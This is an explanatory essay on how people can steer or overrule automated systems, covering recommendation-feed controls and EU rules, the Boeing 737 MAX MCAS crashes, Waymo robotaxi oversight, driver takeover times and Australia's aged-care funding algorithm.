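The control group makes these figures much more convincing than a survey would be, because recommendations drift over time even when nobody presses a button. The ranking of the buttons also makes sense, since the most effective one blocks a channel outright, though similar videos can still come from other channels.

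*The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little* reports that YouTube rejected the study, saying its method ignored how the controls work. YouTube also said it did not want its controls to filter out whole topics, since that could create echo chambers. It has a point about the channel button, which is only meant to remove one channel. "Not interested" is vaguer, but a person who presses it presumably wants fewer videos of that kind. Some of the volunteers Mozilla spoke to had given up on the buttons and watched videos while logged out, or through a VPN, so that those videos wouldn't affect their recommendations.

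*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Recommendations* (2024), by Alexander Liu, Siqi Wu and Paul Resnick, describes a later test with very different results. It used automated accounts instead of volunteers. Each account watched many videos on one topic until the topic filled its homepage, then tried one method of removing it. Pressing "not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations on average. None of the methods had much effect on the suggestions that appear beside a video.

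Both results can be right. The automated accounts had short histories about a single topic and pressed the button repeatedly. When a person who has used YouTube for ten years presses it once, the model gets one new data point alongside thousands of old ones. So the button seems able to work for someone persistent enough, though most people would expect it to work the first time. Mozilla's volunteers are the better guide to ordinary use, although people who install an extension to study YouTube are probably more dissatisfied with it than most. YouTube may also have changed its system between the two tests.

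### What people believe about their feeds

People can try to influence a ranking only if they know it exists. Motahhare Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users for a paper published in 2015, and 25 did not know that Facebook filtered their news feed. The researchers built a tool that showed users all of their friends' posts alongside the ones Facebook had selected for their feed. Many of those who hadn't known about the filtering were surprised and angry. Some had noticed that a friend or relative no longer appeared in their feed and had concluded that the person was hiding posts from them.

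By the end of the study, most participants were content with Facebook's selection. In a follow-up two to six months later, they were about as satisfied as before, but they felt more in control and used the site more actively. The study was small, and far more people have now heard of "the algorithm". The mistake about friends is still instructive because these users were drawing conclusions about their relationships from a ranking they could not see.

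Users who know that a feed is ranked still don't know how the ranking works, so they form what researchers call folk theories, informal beliefs such as "Facebook shows me whoever I comment on most", and act on them. *PILOT* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2025) notes that some users avoid posts they would enjoy because they fear being shown more like them. This also makes the platform's data less accurate, since a model that learns from behaviour will treat the avoidance as a lack of interest.

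A control that doesn't work can still make people happier with a feed. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues gave people a social media feed with settings that either worked or had random effects. People were more satisfied when the feed had settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed did something unexpected, they often blamed themselves, even if the settings were random. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) cites the experiment as evidence that sham controls increase both trust in a system and the feeling of control.

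A company that judges its controls by asking users how they feel could therefore keep a useless button for years. Users also cannot reliably report what a control has done. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of the field, describes an experiment by Felicia Loecherbach in which people could adjust how varied their feed was. The variety they perceived was unrelated to the actual variety. The survey mentions one design that would help, which highlights the posts that changing a setting will add or remove.

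### The right to a feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates these controls in two articles. Article 27 covers online platforms in general, apart from small firms. A platform must state in its terms the main parameters of its recommender system, meaning the most significant criteria for suggesting content and the reasons for their relative importance. If it offers several ways of ordering content, users must be able to switch at any time, using a control that is "directly and easily accessible" from where the ranked content appears, according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3*. Article 38 applies only to the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, such as a chronological list of posts from followed accounts.

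These articles protect a user's ability to leave the profiled feed more firmly than the ability to influence it. Neither article sets a minimum effect for a "dislike". A platform using the invented formula could describe it accurately in its terms, offer a chronological feed, and still keep a dislike button worth 0.4%.

Even the right to switch feeds took a lawsuit to enforce. Facebook and Instagram had a chronological feed, but according to EDRi's *Judge in the Bits of Freedom vs. Meta lawsuit*, Meta hid it behind a logo, and anyone who chose it lost direct access to features such as private messages. Both apps also returned to the profiled feed when the user closed them or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta's Irish subsidiary in September 2025, a few weeks before a parliamentary election.

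On 2 October 2025 the District Court of Amsterdam ruled against Meta in summary proceedings. It found that the option was too hard to reach in several parts of the apps. *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* (Golunova, 2025) explains that the court also objected to making people choose again each time they opened the app. The court said this caused "choice fatigue" and treated it as a dark pattern, a design that manipulates people or wears them down. It ordered Meta to make the choice permanent and easy to find for users in the Netherlands within two weeks, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million.

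Meta argued that any order should lapse after the election and that the changes would take six to twelve months. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) points out that, taken together, these arguments would have meant Meta never complied. The appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year, and Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. Around 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March because of bugs that Meta said it was still fixing.

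Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) deals mostly with urgency and penalties, because Meta withdrew its main objections before the hearing and said it would pursue them in full proceedings. The judges upheld the order on 10 March and doubled the limit on the penalty to €10 million, roughly half an hour of Meta's worldwide revenue. They also rejected one of Bits of Freedom's complaints, finding that Instagram users could be expected to recognise a small downward arrow as a menu. They did not rule on the features users lose when they switch, because Bits of Freedom had not made a claim about them.

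Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. If Meta wins, it could go back to the version of the feed it uses in the rest of the EU.

Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) describes months of repeated testing, with help from users and technical experts, to check whether Meta had obeyed the court order. Meta released the changes in phases and often showed different groups different versions of the same screen, so the testers could not tell whether an odd result was a bug, an experiment or a breach of the order. In August 2026 they concluded that Meta seemed to comply with the whole order. A court that orders this kind of change could make compliance easier to check by also requiring the company to supply test accounts and a dated record of which users have which version.

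### What the European Commission has done

The European Commission supervises the largest platforms under the DSA, but as of July 2026 it had not officially said what an "easily accessible" control must look like, according to Fabbri. Meta cited this in its defence and argued that the matter belonged to European regulators, not national courts.

The Commission has also acted on recommender systems at two shopping sites. In June 2025 it made binding a set of commitments by AliExpress, including on the transparency of its recommendations, as Chapman (2025) describes in *Lessons From AliExpress’ Binding Commitments Under EU's Digital Services Act*. The case closest to Articles 27 and 38 is the Commission's investigation of Shein, which covers the disclosure of main parameters and the option without profiling, according to *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services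 Act* (European Commission, 2026).

The European Commission has based its actions against social media companies mainly on Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act, which require the largest platforms to assess the risks of their design and reduce them effectively. In February 2026, it provisionally found that TikTok's screen-time tools did little because users could easily dismiss them, and that its parental controls required time and skill from parents. In July, it told Meta, also provisionally, to make its recommendations on Facebook and Instagram "less engagement-oriented".

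On 6 November 2026, the European Commission issued a finding on "rabbit holes", in which TikTok's For You feed keeps showing videos about sadness or body image to someone who has watched a few. *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission judged the "not interested" button ineffective at reducing harmful recommendations. The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to what users explicitly ask for, stop relying on viewing time, and make its controls easier to reach. In the invented formula, dropping viewing time would raise the effect of a dislike from 0.4% to 10%.

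TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct control over what they see. It can still reply before the Commission makes a final decision. If the Commission rules against TikTok, it could fine the company up to 6% of its annual revenue.

TikTok's risk report gives little evidence that its safeguards work. The company uses what it calls dispersion models to avoid showing many similar videos in a row, when each is within the rules but a long run of them could be harmful. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, notes that the report does not specify how much repetition TikTok tolerates. As evidence that the remaining risk is moderate, TikTok cites removals of videos that broke the rules, although the dispersion models are meant for videos that comply with them. It also reports how many people use its feed controls,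 but not how their feeds change afterwards. A better measure would be the number of similar videos a user sees in the week after pressing "not interested", compared with a group whose presses had no effect, as in Mozilla's experiment.

### Feeds that take instructions

A dislike records that a user objected to a video but not why. The reason may be the topic, the presenter, the tone, or having seen the video too many times. In 2025 and 2026 several platforms introduced controls that let people be more specific. TikTok added sliders for about ten broad topics in June 2025. In December Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" in the United States, which lists the topics it has inferred from a person's viewing and lets them ask for more or less of each. YouTube began testing a feed that users steer with a written request. On Threads, Meta's text app, people can write a post that begins "Dear Algo"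 and says what they want to see, and the feed adjusts for three days. Those posts are public, so the feature is a poor choice for sensitive requests, such as asking for fewer videos about eating disorders.

The companies have said much more about what these tools are for than about how much they change a feed. More detailed evidence comes from research prototypes, which are small. Goyal and colleagues built one, PILOT, on the social network Bluesky, which lets outsiders create feeds from its live posts. Users can filter posts out or give a topic a positive or negative weight. They can also type a request in ordinary language, which a language model turns into proposed rules for them to accept or reject. A fixed formula, not the language model, scores the posts by combining each post's age with the user's weights, so PILOT can show which rule moved a post up or down.

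Seven people tried an early version, and ten others compared three versions of the finished one. The simplest version had only buttons on each post, and seven participants found that the software had inferred the wrong reason for their reaction. Several people found a simpler version more tiring than one with more controls, and their trust depended more on seeing a request take effect and being able to correct it than on how much they could express. They used filters for things they never wanted to see and weights for milder preferences. When they had all the controls, they reacted to posts as they read and tidied up their stored rules later.

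Those rules also cause a problem that the researchers call "preference debt". Someone who mutes a politician during an election may have forgotten about it a year later and wonder why there seems to be so little news in their feed. A platform could let such rules expire, or occasionally ask users whether they still want them.

A study of ten people can show how a design goes wrong, but not whether millions would keep using it. An earlier Bluesky prototype, Bonsai, also built feeds from written requests. Its users liked seeing how the feed worked, but found that it took more effort than the feeds they were used to.

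### Do people want this control?

Platforms can fairly reply that most people never use the controls, and *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* agrees. Fabbri ends his defence of the Dutch ruling by asking whether people will use the choice they have won. The Commission does not know either, and in August 2025 it invited bids for research into, among other things, how often people use such options.

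Low use is weak evidence of low demand, though, when the control is hard to find, forgets the user's choice or has little effect. Liu, Wu and Resnick surveyed 300 American YouTube users and found that 44% did not know the "not interested" button existed. Of those who knew, 83% had used it to remove unwanted recommendations. A chronological feed that resets every time the app closes will also get little use, even if people prefer it. The Dutch version that keeps the user's choice is a fairer test of demand. Meta could settle much of the argument by publishing how many people switched and how many stayed.

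The deeper objection is that people don't want what they say they want. Someone might ask for documentaries but watch celebrity gossip, so a feed built on her requests would bore her. Some evidence for this comes from an experiment during the 2020 US election, in which Andrew Guess and colleagues moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, though less uncivil language on Facebook. The researchers detected no significant effect on political polarisation.

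People may spend less time on an app because the feed got worse or because they found it easier to put down. Viewing time alone doesn't show which, so researchers have to ask. In 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about posts from their ranked feed and from a chronological one. Users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, but not the ranked political posts, which were angrier and more hostile to the other side.

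A platform can keep using behaviour to rank the subjects a person hasn't mentioned, while following her explicit requests on the subjects she has. If she asks for less gossip and then misses it, she can withdraw the request in a few seconds, but she can't withdraw an inference from her viewing time unless the platform shows it to her.

Feed controls do little for the people least able to use them. A teenager absorbed in weight-loss videos may well ask for more, and her parents may never open the settings. The platform has to limit repetition by default in cases like hers, as TikTok says its dispersion models do, and measure whether the limit works.

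## Giving pilots, drivers and passengers an override

Pilots, drivers and passengers can't get out of a moving aircraft or car when its software goes wrong, so they need an override that works within seconds. To use it, they have to know that the system is acting, see that it is wrong, and have a way to stop it and enough time to do so. They also have to be able to handle the aircraft or car afterwards. If any of these conditions isn't met, the override may fail.

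The Boeing 737 MAX was weak on all five. Two of the aircraft crashed, off Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

### How MCAS took control

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them further forward. When the nose was very high, the engines produced extra lift that changed how the controls felt. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the aircraft handle like its predecessors, as AirlineRatings explains. MCAS brought the nose down by tilting the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

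The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. If the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and that sensor's reading was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the electric trim switches on the control column. Five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS pushed the nose down again if the same sensor's reading was still too high, so a sensor stuck on a false high reading could trigger it repeatedly.

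Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It assumed that pilots would treat a malfunction as a runaway stabiliser, for which they memorise a procedure. They flip two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, then move it by hand with a wheel beside the seat. But MCAS kept stopping and starting, unlike a classic runaway, which is continuous. The false reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with alerts about speed and altitude. Most MAX aircraft had no working alert for a disagreement between the two sensors, because Boeing's software mistakenly made it work only with an optional display.

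The faulty sensor on the Lion Air jet that crashed off Indonesia read about 21 degrees too high. A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019). The same fault had appeared on the previous flight. That crew, helped by an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, used the cutout switches and reached Jakarta, but did not fully report the problem. The next day's captain did not use the cutout switches. He countered MCAS more than 20 times with the trim switches, then handed control to his first officer, who trimmed too little. Near the end, the first officer was pulling the column with 103 pounds of force.

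Before the second crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had reminded pilots of the runaway procedure. The Ethiopian Airlines crew used the cutout switches. On earlier 737s, one of the two switches disconnected only the automatic trim and left the pilots' electric trim working. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both, so stopping MCAS left the crew with only the hand wheel.

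The crew could not turn the trim wheel. The engines were still at take-off power, and the aircraft was flying faster than its maximum operating speed. Air loads on the tail grow with speed, and pulling back on the column to hold the nose up adds to the load on the mechanism the wheel moves. Pilots can ease that load by briefly letting the nose drop while they turn the wheel, but the aircraft loses height when they do this, and it was flying low. Flight data indicate that the crew then restored electric power. MCAS activated again, and the aircraft dived into the ground six minutes after take-off.

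The FAA cleared a redesigned MAX to fly in November 2020.

| What the pilot needs | Before the crashes | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| To know the system is acting | No mention of MCAS in the manual | MCAS in the manual and in mandatory simulator training |
| To see that it is wrong | A false stall warning, and usually no alert for disagreeing sensors | A working alert on every aircraft |
| A way to stop it | Cutout switches that also disable electric trim | The same switches, but MCAS shuts itself off if the sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
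| Time | A new push five seconds after each correction | One push for each time the nose rises too high |
| A machine they can handle | A stabiliser that could overpower the control column | Always enough force from the column to counter MCAS |

The most useful changes in the last column reduce the need for an override. The hand wheel is still hard to turn at high speed, but MCAS should no longer force pilots to turn it. A single bad sensor can still set off a false stall warning, so European and Canadian regulators allowed crews to silence it by pulling a circuit breaker.

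### How investigators divided the blame

In *Lion Air Flight 610*, Molloy (2019) summarises the nine contributing factors listed by Indonesia's investigators. They included Boeing's assumptions about pilots and its reliance on one sensor, but also poor maintenance and the crew's handling of the emergency. In *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*, Karmini and Mason (2019) of the Associated Press note the finding that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to a malfunction.

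Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, blamed MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and its French counterpart, the BEA, agreed that MCAS was central but thought the report included too little about the crew. The NTSB (2023) also disputed several other findings, and attributed the sensor's failure to a bird strike. Aviation Week's *French, U.S. Investigators* describes the BEA's interest in the 75 seconds between the first stall warning and the first MCAS activation, when the alerts should have prompted specific responses. The BEA wrote that the crew's "inadequate actions" in this phase played a role, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error*.

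The BEA's criticism may well be right, since reducing thrust would have made the wheel easier to turn. But the override was still not a sound basis for certifying the airliner, because an experienced Boeing test pilot had failed to use it in time. A US House committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react to a faulty MCAS within four seconds. In a simulator in 2012, the test pilot had taken more than ten and had judged the result catastrophic.

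### Who can control a driverless taxi

A robotaxi divides the driver's role among several people, and Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, gives its passengers very little of it. According to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), riders can change the pickup or drop-off point, sound the horn to find their car, and use a screen to signal that they urgently need help. They can also ask the car to pull over, but the car selects where to stop. They have no authority to steer or brake.

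The company can also act against a passenger's wishes. Police1's *Waymo calls cops on passengers, delivers them to Calif. police* (2026) describes a ride in San Mateo in which teenagers allegedly drank and fired water-bead guns. Waymo contacted the police, and the car waited in a parking lot until officers arrived.

Remote assistants have less power over robotaxis than many people assume. They don't watch each trip. Waymo says its cars send them questions in uncertain situations and can reject the answers. The company told Congress that some US staff could prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph, but had never done so outside training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. Tesla's remote staff can take direct control and have occasionally driven its cars at up to 10 mph, according to techyes' *Robotaxi remote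 assistance markey investigation waymo tesla*.

California gives emergency officials more control over autonomous cars than it gives passengers. Under state law, officials must be able to reach a remote human operator through the car within 30 seconds. The operator must be able to immobilise the car, make it move as the official directs, or let the official move it, according to the text of the law reproduced by FindLaw. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that officials can declare an area off limits, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

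### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waited in intersections and traffic lanes until the company suspended its service.

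The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars, because Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* cites company data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

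Officials struggled to reach anyone who could help. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and that one employee spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That can be enough on a normal day. Suppose each request takes 30 seconds, so 70 assistants can answer 140 a minute. If a power cut raises demand to 200 a minute, the queue grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait more than four minutes. The stopped cars also block others, which may then request help too.

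In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car that stops in a live lane to wait for help arguably does not deserve its "level 4" rating, because a level 4 car should be able to reach a safe state without a person. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about power outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. That should shorten the queue of requests for help, but it removes some of the human checks, so Waymo needs to be confident that its cars were right nearly every time they requested one. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company apologised but declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

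### Closed lanes and hand signals

Police officers and road workers override the normal rules of the road every day, by waving drivers through a red light or closing a lane. Waymo's cars had repeated trouble with such overrides in 2026. In June the company recalled thousands of them for a software fix after regulators cited 13 cases of its cars entering construction zones in April and May. On 6 November, a driverless Waymo tried to get around police cars that were holding back freeway traffic while officers cleared debris. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* reports that the officers had to close the gap to stop it.

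Five days later, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Regulators also cited three cars that had driven into active roadworks on a closed stretch of Route 101. Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other markets. It said that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything in the California incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026). On 20 November, Waymo issued another recall, covering closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand.

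Obeying hand signals is difficult partly because anyone can give them. Hogan asks in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* what the car should do if the person waving it through a red light isn't a police officer. A car that obeys everyone is easy to hijack, and one that waits for proof may ignore a real officer. When the car is unsure, it can usually stop short of the junction and ask for help, but the power cut showed how quickly that can go wrong on a large scale.

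### How long people need to take over

Some cars drive themselves under limited conditions and hand control back to the driver when they reach those limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how long drivers need to take over. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the steering wheel by more than two degrees. A meta-analysis of 520 cases that it cites found an average of 2.72 seconds, but the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car covers 91 metres in 2.72 seconds and 660 metres in 19.79 seconds.

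In a separate set of 1,143 takeovers reported by car makers, drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to take over. These were trained test drivers, so ordinary owners probably need longer. Traffic also slows drivers down. In one experiment, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds on a quiet road and 3.52 seconds on a crowded one.

Researchers often give drivers seven seconds between the request to take over and the hazard. Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this is too short for many drivers, who may have their hands on the wheel but not yet understand the situation. In the studies they compared, the recommended time exceeded the average takeover time by about six seconds. But they warn against making the time as long as possible, because drivers can mistake a very early request for a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long its driver will need and add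 a buffer.

The average takeover time is the wrong basis for the design. Some drivers take much longer to respond, so a limit that suits the average driver leaves many others without enough time.

Drivers in these experiments also have an advantage that the 737 MAX pilots lacked, because the car asks them to take over. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that in ordinary assisted driving, drivers start many takeovers themselves, so there is no request from which to measure their response time. It also notes that a quick takeover is not necessarily a safe one. A driver who must first notice the fault will generally need more time than one who hears an alarm.

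### When an override does harm

Some machines, such as airbags, have to act faster than a person can. On 17 November 2026, a Waymo stopped on trolley tracks in San Diego reversed through a lowered barrier to get clear, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. The car should not have been there, but if it had needed to wait for a remote assistant's approval, it might still have been on the tracks when the train came.

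People can also overrule a machine that is right. In July 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on a collision course over southern Germany. The airliner's collision-avoidance system told its pilots to climb, but an air traffic controller who had not seen that instruction told them to descend. They obeyed the controller. The cargo jet was also descending, as its own system had instructed, and the two aircraft collided, killing 71 people. International rules now make clear that pilots should follow the system when it conflicts with a controller.

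A passenger's brake pedal could do harm in the same way. Suppose that in a million robotaxi trips, the software makes ten mistakes that would each cause a crash, and passengers brake in time to prevent three of those crashes. Suppose they also brake needlessly 500 times, and one needless stop in 100 causes a crash. The pedal then prevents three crashes and causes five. If passengers braked needlessly only 100 times, it would prevent three and cause one. As the software improves, the pedal prevents fewer crashes, but the needless stops continue. Letting passengers ask the car to pull over is a reasonable compromise for most trips because the car can choose a safe place to stop, but it is too slow to prevent an imminent collision.

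People are also poor at monitoring these machines, and telling them to pay attention will not fix that. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They began missing noticeably more of them within the first half hour. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described another problem that telling operators to pay attention will not fix. Automation takes over the easy work and leaves the emergencies to people, who no longer get the practice they need to handle them.

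### When the person in the seat takes the blame

A company can keep a person nominally in control and then hold that person responsible when the machine fails. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, but this protects the system rather than the person. Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) gives airline pilots as an obvious example, because US rules make them responsible for an aircraft even while software is flying it.

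Memex's *Moral crumple zones* applies the idea to Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The NTSB found that the software detected Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, and had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. Vasquez had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged her but not Uber, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

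The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause, but it also faulted Uber for doing too little about the complacency that develops when people monitor automation. Elish argues that responsibility should roughly match control, and this applies even when the operator is partly at fault, as Vasquez was. Uber had far more control over the braking, the staffing and the software than its driver did. The same mismatch exists in an office where a caseworker signs results that she is not allowed to change.

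A driverless taxi has no driver to blame, which makes it easier to hold the company responsible. Under California's 2026 rules, police can issue a notice to the manufacturer for a moving violation by one of its cars.

### Testing an override before release

The builder should test the override with people who did not design it, early enough to change the machine if they fail.

1. List the faults that could make the machine act dangerously, starting with any single sensor, connection or map entry on which it depends.
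2. Find the deadline for each fault. In a simulator, start the fault and correct it slightly later on each run. If a correction after eight seconds works and one after nine does not, people have eight seconds to notice the fault, decide what to do and act.
3. Recruit ordinary users, including inexperienced and physically weaker ones. Let them monitor normal operation for long enough to become bored, and don't tell them when a fault will come or what it will be.
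4. Reproduce everything the fault would cause, including false alarms. The NTSB found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of unintended MCAS activation had left out the other warnings that a failed sensor would trigger.
5. Record when each person notices the fault, acts, and regains full control, at the highest speed and load the machine allows. Count everyone who misses the deadline, whatever the average time. If 59 people all succeed, the builder can be 95% confident that at least 95% of similar users would. Showing 99% takes 299 successes in a row. Where a failure could kill a planeload of people, even 99% is too low, and the builder should remove the fault instead of relying on the override.
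6. Overload any remote support. Have the whole fleet ask for help at once, with part of the phone network down and the police calling the hotline, and measure the longest wait.
7. Run sessions without a fault, count the needless takeovers, and estimate how many crashes they would cause.
8. Repeat the tests whenever the system gains more power over the machine. Boeing originally limited each MCAS push to 0.6 degrees, and raised the limit to 2.5 late in development without fully reassessing what would happen if it activated by mistake.

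## Letting officials overrule an algorithm

A caseworker who disagrees with an algorithm may not have permission to overrule it. Since 1 November 2025, an algorithm has set how much home care the Australian government funds for older people. Trained assessors interview each applicant and enter the answers, but they cannot legally change the result.

### How the Integrated Assessment Tool sets a funding level

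The Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) is a digital questionnaire whose answers feed into a formula. An assessor works through it with the applicant, which can take three hours when the person's needs are complex, and chooses from 11 clinically validated tests of things like memory, mobility and mood. The formula then places the person at a funding level in Support at Home (the national home-care programme), assigns them to a programme of more basic help, or classes them as ineligible for ongoing care. Support at Home opened with eight ongoing levels, worth roughly A$11,000 to A$78,000 a year. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority, which affects how long they wait.

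The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), a set of internal papers released under freedom of information law, describes three steps in the formula. It first identifies what the person can do unaided, then how well their needs are already met, and finally adds "compounding factors", which make one person's care more complicated than that of others with similar abilities and support. The legal rules set out the first two steps but not the regression equations used in the third. In October 2025 an official wrote that outside experts could scrutinise the algorithm because "it is not a black box model", but it was a black box for applicants, who could not see the third step.

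Assessors can also type notes, but the formula doesn't use them, officials told a Senate inquiry, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. Suppose an assessor writes that a client's daughter, who does all the cooking, is about to move abroad. If none of the structured questions covers this, the note can affect the support plan but not the budget.

The formula settles the outcome, although on paper a second official, called an assessment delegate, makes the decision. Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for if she couldn't change the result. Julia Atkinson of the health department replied that the delegate checks that the assessor has filled in the tool properly. She said the assessor's own decision was "to run the algorithm" and confirm that the answers described the person accurately.

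### How the override disappeared

Assessors could override the tool when the department first tried it in 2022, with actors playing the applicants. A national trial in 2023 collected 22,002 real assessments, which the department used to build the classification. Taylor Fry, a consultancy that reviewed the trial data, expected further testing to determine how far a human would keep the final say. It said it would be prudent to run such a system for a period before using it to set anyone's funding. It also warned that its opinion took into account the possibility that a human would make the final decision, and that it had not examined whether the system was good enough to do without one.

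Officials told the inquiry that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget. But the assessors' manual did not set out the new limits until version 8.1, which the department released on 31 October 2025, the day before the programme began. Assessors could still override the tool to recommend short-term care or a residential home, but not to move somebody from level 3 to level 4. The same limits applied to Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, for whom the department suggested culturally appropriate tests instead. The department called the new limits a clarification. The override button stayed in the software, and officials planned to monitor who used it.

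The main reason they gave was consistency. Greg Pugh, a senior official, told the inquiry that under the old system people with similar needs got very different packages depending on where they lived and who assessed them. About 20–25% of packages in 2024–25 were at the highest level, but in some jurisdictions the share reached 60%. He also pointed to A$4 billion in allocated funding that people had not spent, as a sign that some had received more than they needed.

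The regional gap is hard to explain by differences in health alone. It is a good argument against letting each assessor decide freely, but a weaker one against a limited override that requires written reasons. The unspent money is ambiguous, since people also leave funds unspent when local providers have no staff, or save the money for when their health gets worse.

### What the Ombudsman found

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry in April 2026 and published the results on 26 October. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably, that public information did not adequately explain how answers led to results, and that without more transparency the IAT was a "technological black box".

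The report also found that the department had not followed two recommendations of the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that used automation to raise welfare debts. One was to give people explanations in plain language, a way to seek review, and public access to the rules and algorithms. The other was to have a body that monitors and audits automated decisions. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether the published details would let independent specialists recalculate a person's result.

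In its defence, the department cited the 2023 trial and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that had led to changes in the algorithm. The Ombudsman answered that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. This may also explain why, according to Aged Care Guide, a Senate committee heard that the department never trialled the algorithm before launch. Both accounts can be true if the trials tested the questions and supplied the data but never tested the finished formula. The data used to build a formula can't by themselves show how well it works on new people.

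The investigation did not check whether the tool's results were clinically correct, and nobody else has published a reliable error rate. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* reports that Ageing Australia, an industry body, has more than 150 examples of incorrect results, which shows that errors occur but not how often.

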